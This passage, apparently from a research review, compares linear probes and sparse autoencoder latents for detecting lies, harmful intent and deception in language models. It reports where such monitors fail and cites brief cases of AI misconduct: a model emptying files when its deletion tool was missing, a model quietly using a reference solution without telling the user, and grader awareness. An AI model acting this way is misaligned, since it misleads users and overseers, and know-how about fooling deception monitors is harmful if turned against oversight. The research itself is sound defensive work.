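| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The activations contain information about all four kinds of lie, but a direction that works for one can fail for another. In the last row, the probe is usually more active on honest answers than on lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way from a direct fabrication. The probe might instead track a surface feature, such as confident claims, that was more common in lies in its training data but is more common in honest answers here. Liars' Bench had found an AUROC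 of 0.12 on the same kind of lie in a different model, so the reversal is not specific to Mistral.

Recall alone would be very misleading in the third row. With an AUROC of 0.31, the threshold that gives 76% recall must also flag at least 59% of the honest answers. The follow-up design also transferred poorly when trained on the general examples, with AUROCs from 0.12 to 0.55 at the same depth.

A search that combines several kinds of deception may miss units that are useful for only one of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe for all types raised AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is partly inflated because the best probe for each type was chosen using the test results. On synthetic data, however, probes matched to a type known in advance also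 often beat the baseline.

A probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at strict thresholds, even on a single kind of deception. This was true of the falsification probe that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Should one latent be expected to carry the behavior?

Direct comparisons mostly favor probes over single latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the test prompts.

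Some of the shortfall comes from the SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of activations. On the new prompts, these probes' AUROC was about 0.05 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between latents and probes.

A probe with enough data to learn its weights can succeed where every individual latent fails, because it can combine many weak signals. Suppose 20 latents each carry a little independent information about a behavior, with a d′ of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.69. Their sum has a d′ of 0.7 × √20, or 3.1, and an AUROC of about 0.99. With only 20 positives, more than 100 of 100,000 null latents would score above 0.69 by chance, so an analyst who read only the top 20 by AUROC would miss most of the useful ones.

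In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison with 113 classification datasets. They chose 16 or 128 latents by mean difference, trained probes on them, and tested whether adding these SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With balanced classes and plenty of examples, they picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

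They also varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the SAE probes brought no average improvement at any share. This is only modest evidence about rare behavior, because even 5% is 500 times as common as one in 10,000. The study also measured AUROC, so it tested whether the methods could learn from unbalanced examples but not whether their flags would remain precise in ordinary traffic.

Some single latents detected simple concepts very well. One had an AUROC of 0.99 for English prompts containing the phrase "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase. A latent found in one deception scenario may similarly fail to detect deception in another.

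These comparisons set a demanding standard for latents, though, because they test whether a latent covers a whole category and score it mainly by AUROC. A latent that perfectly identified one uncommon type of attack but missed all the others would still get a low AUROC. The results therefore make it unlikely that one latent covers all deception, but they don't show whether some latents cover particular forms of it.

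Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not determine why single latents did badly. The model may have a unified concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn, in which case better SAEs would help. Or the model may have no such concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would contain no latent for it, and researchers would have to look for the components of harmful intent instead.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

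To train a linear probe, researchers must know what they are looking for. SAEs learn their latents without labels, so their defenders argue that SAEs can reveal things no one would have thought to probe for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention this as one reason people expect SAEs to help with safety, but the surprises in their own work were more about the data than the model.

In an early version of their experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The SAE therefore contributed to the probes' excellent results, since probes trained on the uncorrected data would probably have learned the same shortcuts.

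Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent that responded mostly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a period. But they also found this flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that punctuation activated it most.

A single latent can also be less affected by wrong labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often conflicted with the labels, and most of the sentences where it did were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models contradicted the labels of 25% of the sentences in a sample. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents or a standard linear probe did, probably because a single latent has little capacity to fit labeling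 errors. This could be valuable for deception data, where labels are often disputed.

Of these examples, Anthropic's April search came closest to discovering unexpected misconduct. A team collecting examples of sabotage would probably not have thought of a model that empties files because its deletion tool is missing. But distress was already on Anthropic's list of concepts, and probes can also find behavior that researchers didn't expect. In June, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had used a reference solution from the project's history without telling the user.

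An SAE also cannot reveal anything missing from its dictionary. In June, Anthropic tried and failed to use SAEs to measure whether the model was aware that its work would be graded. Using its natural language autoencoder, Anthropic found frequent signs of this awareness in some coding tasks, and probes built from contrasting prompts supported the finding. Anthropic suggests that either the SAEs lacked the relevant latents or its method of interpreting them was inadequate, probably because awareness of a grader is a complex concept made up of simpler ones. Deception may well be a similar concept.
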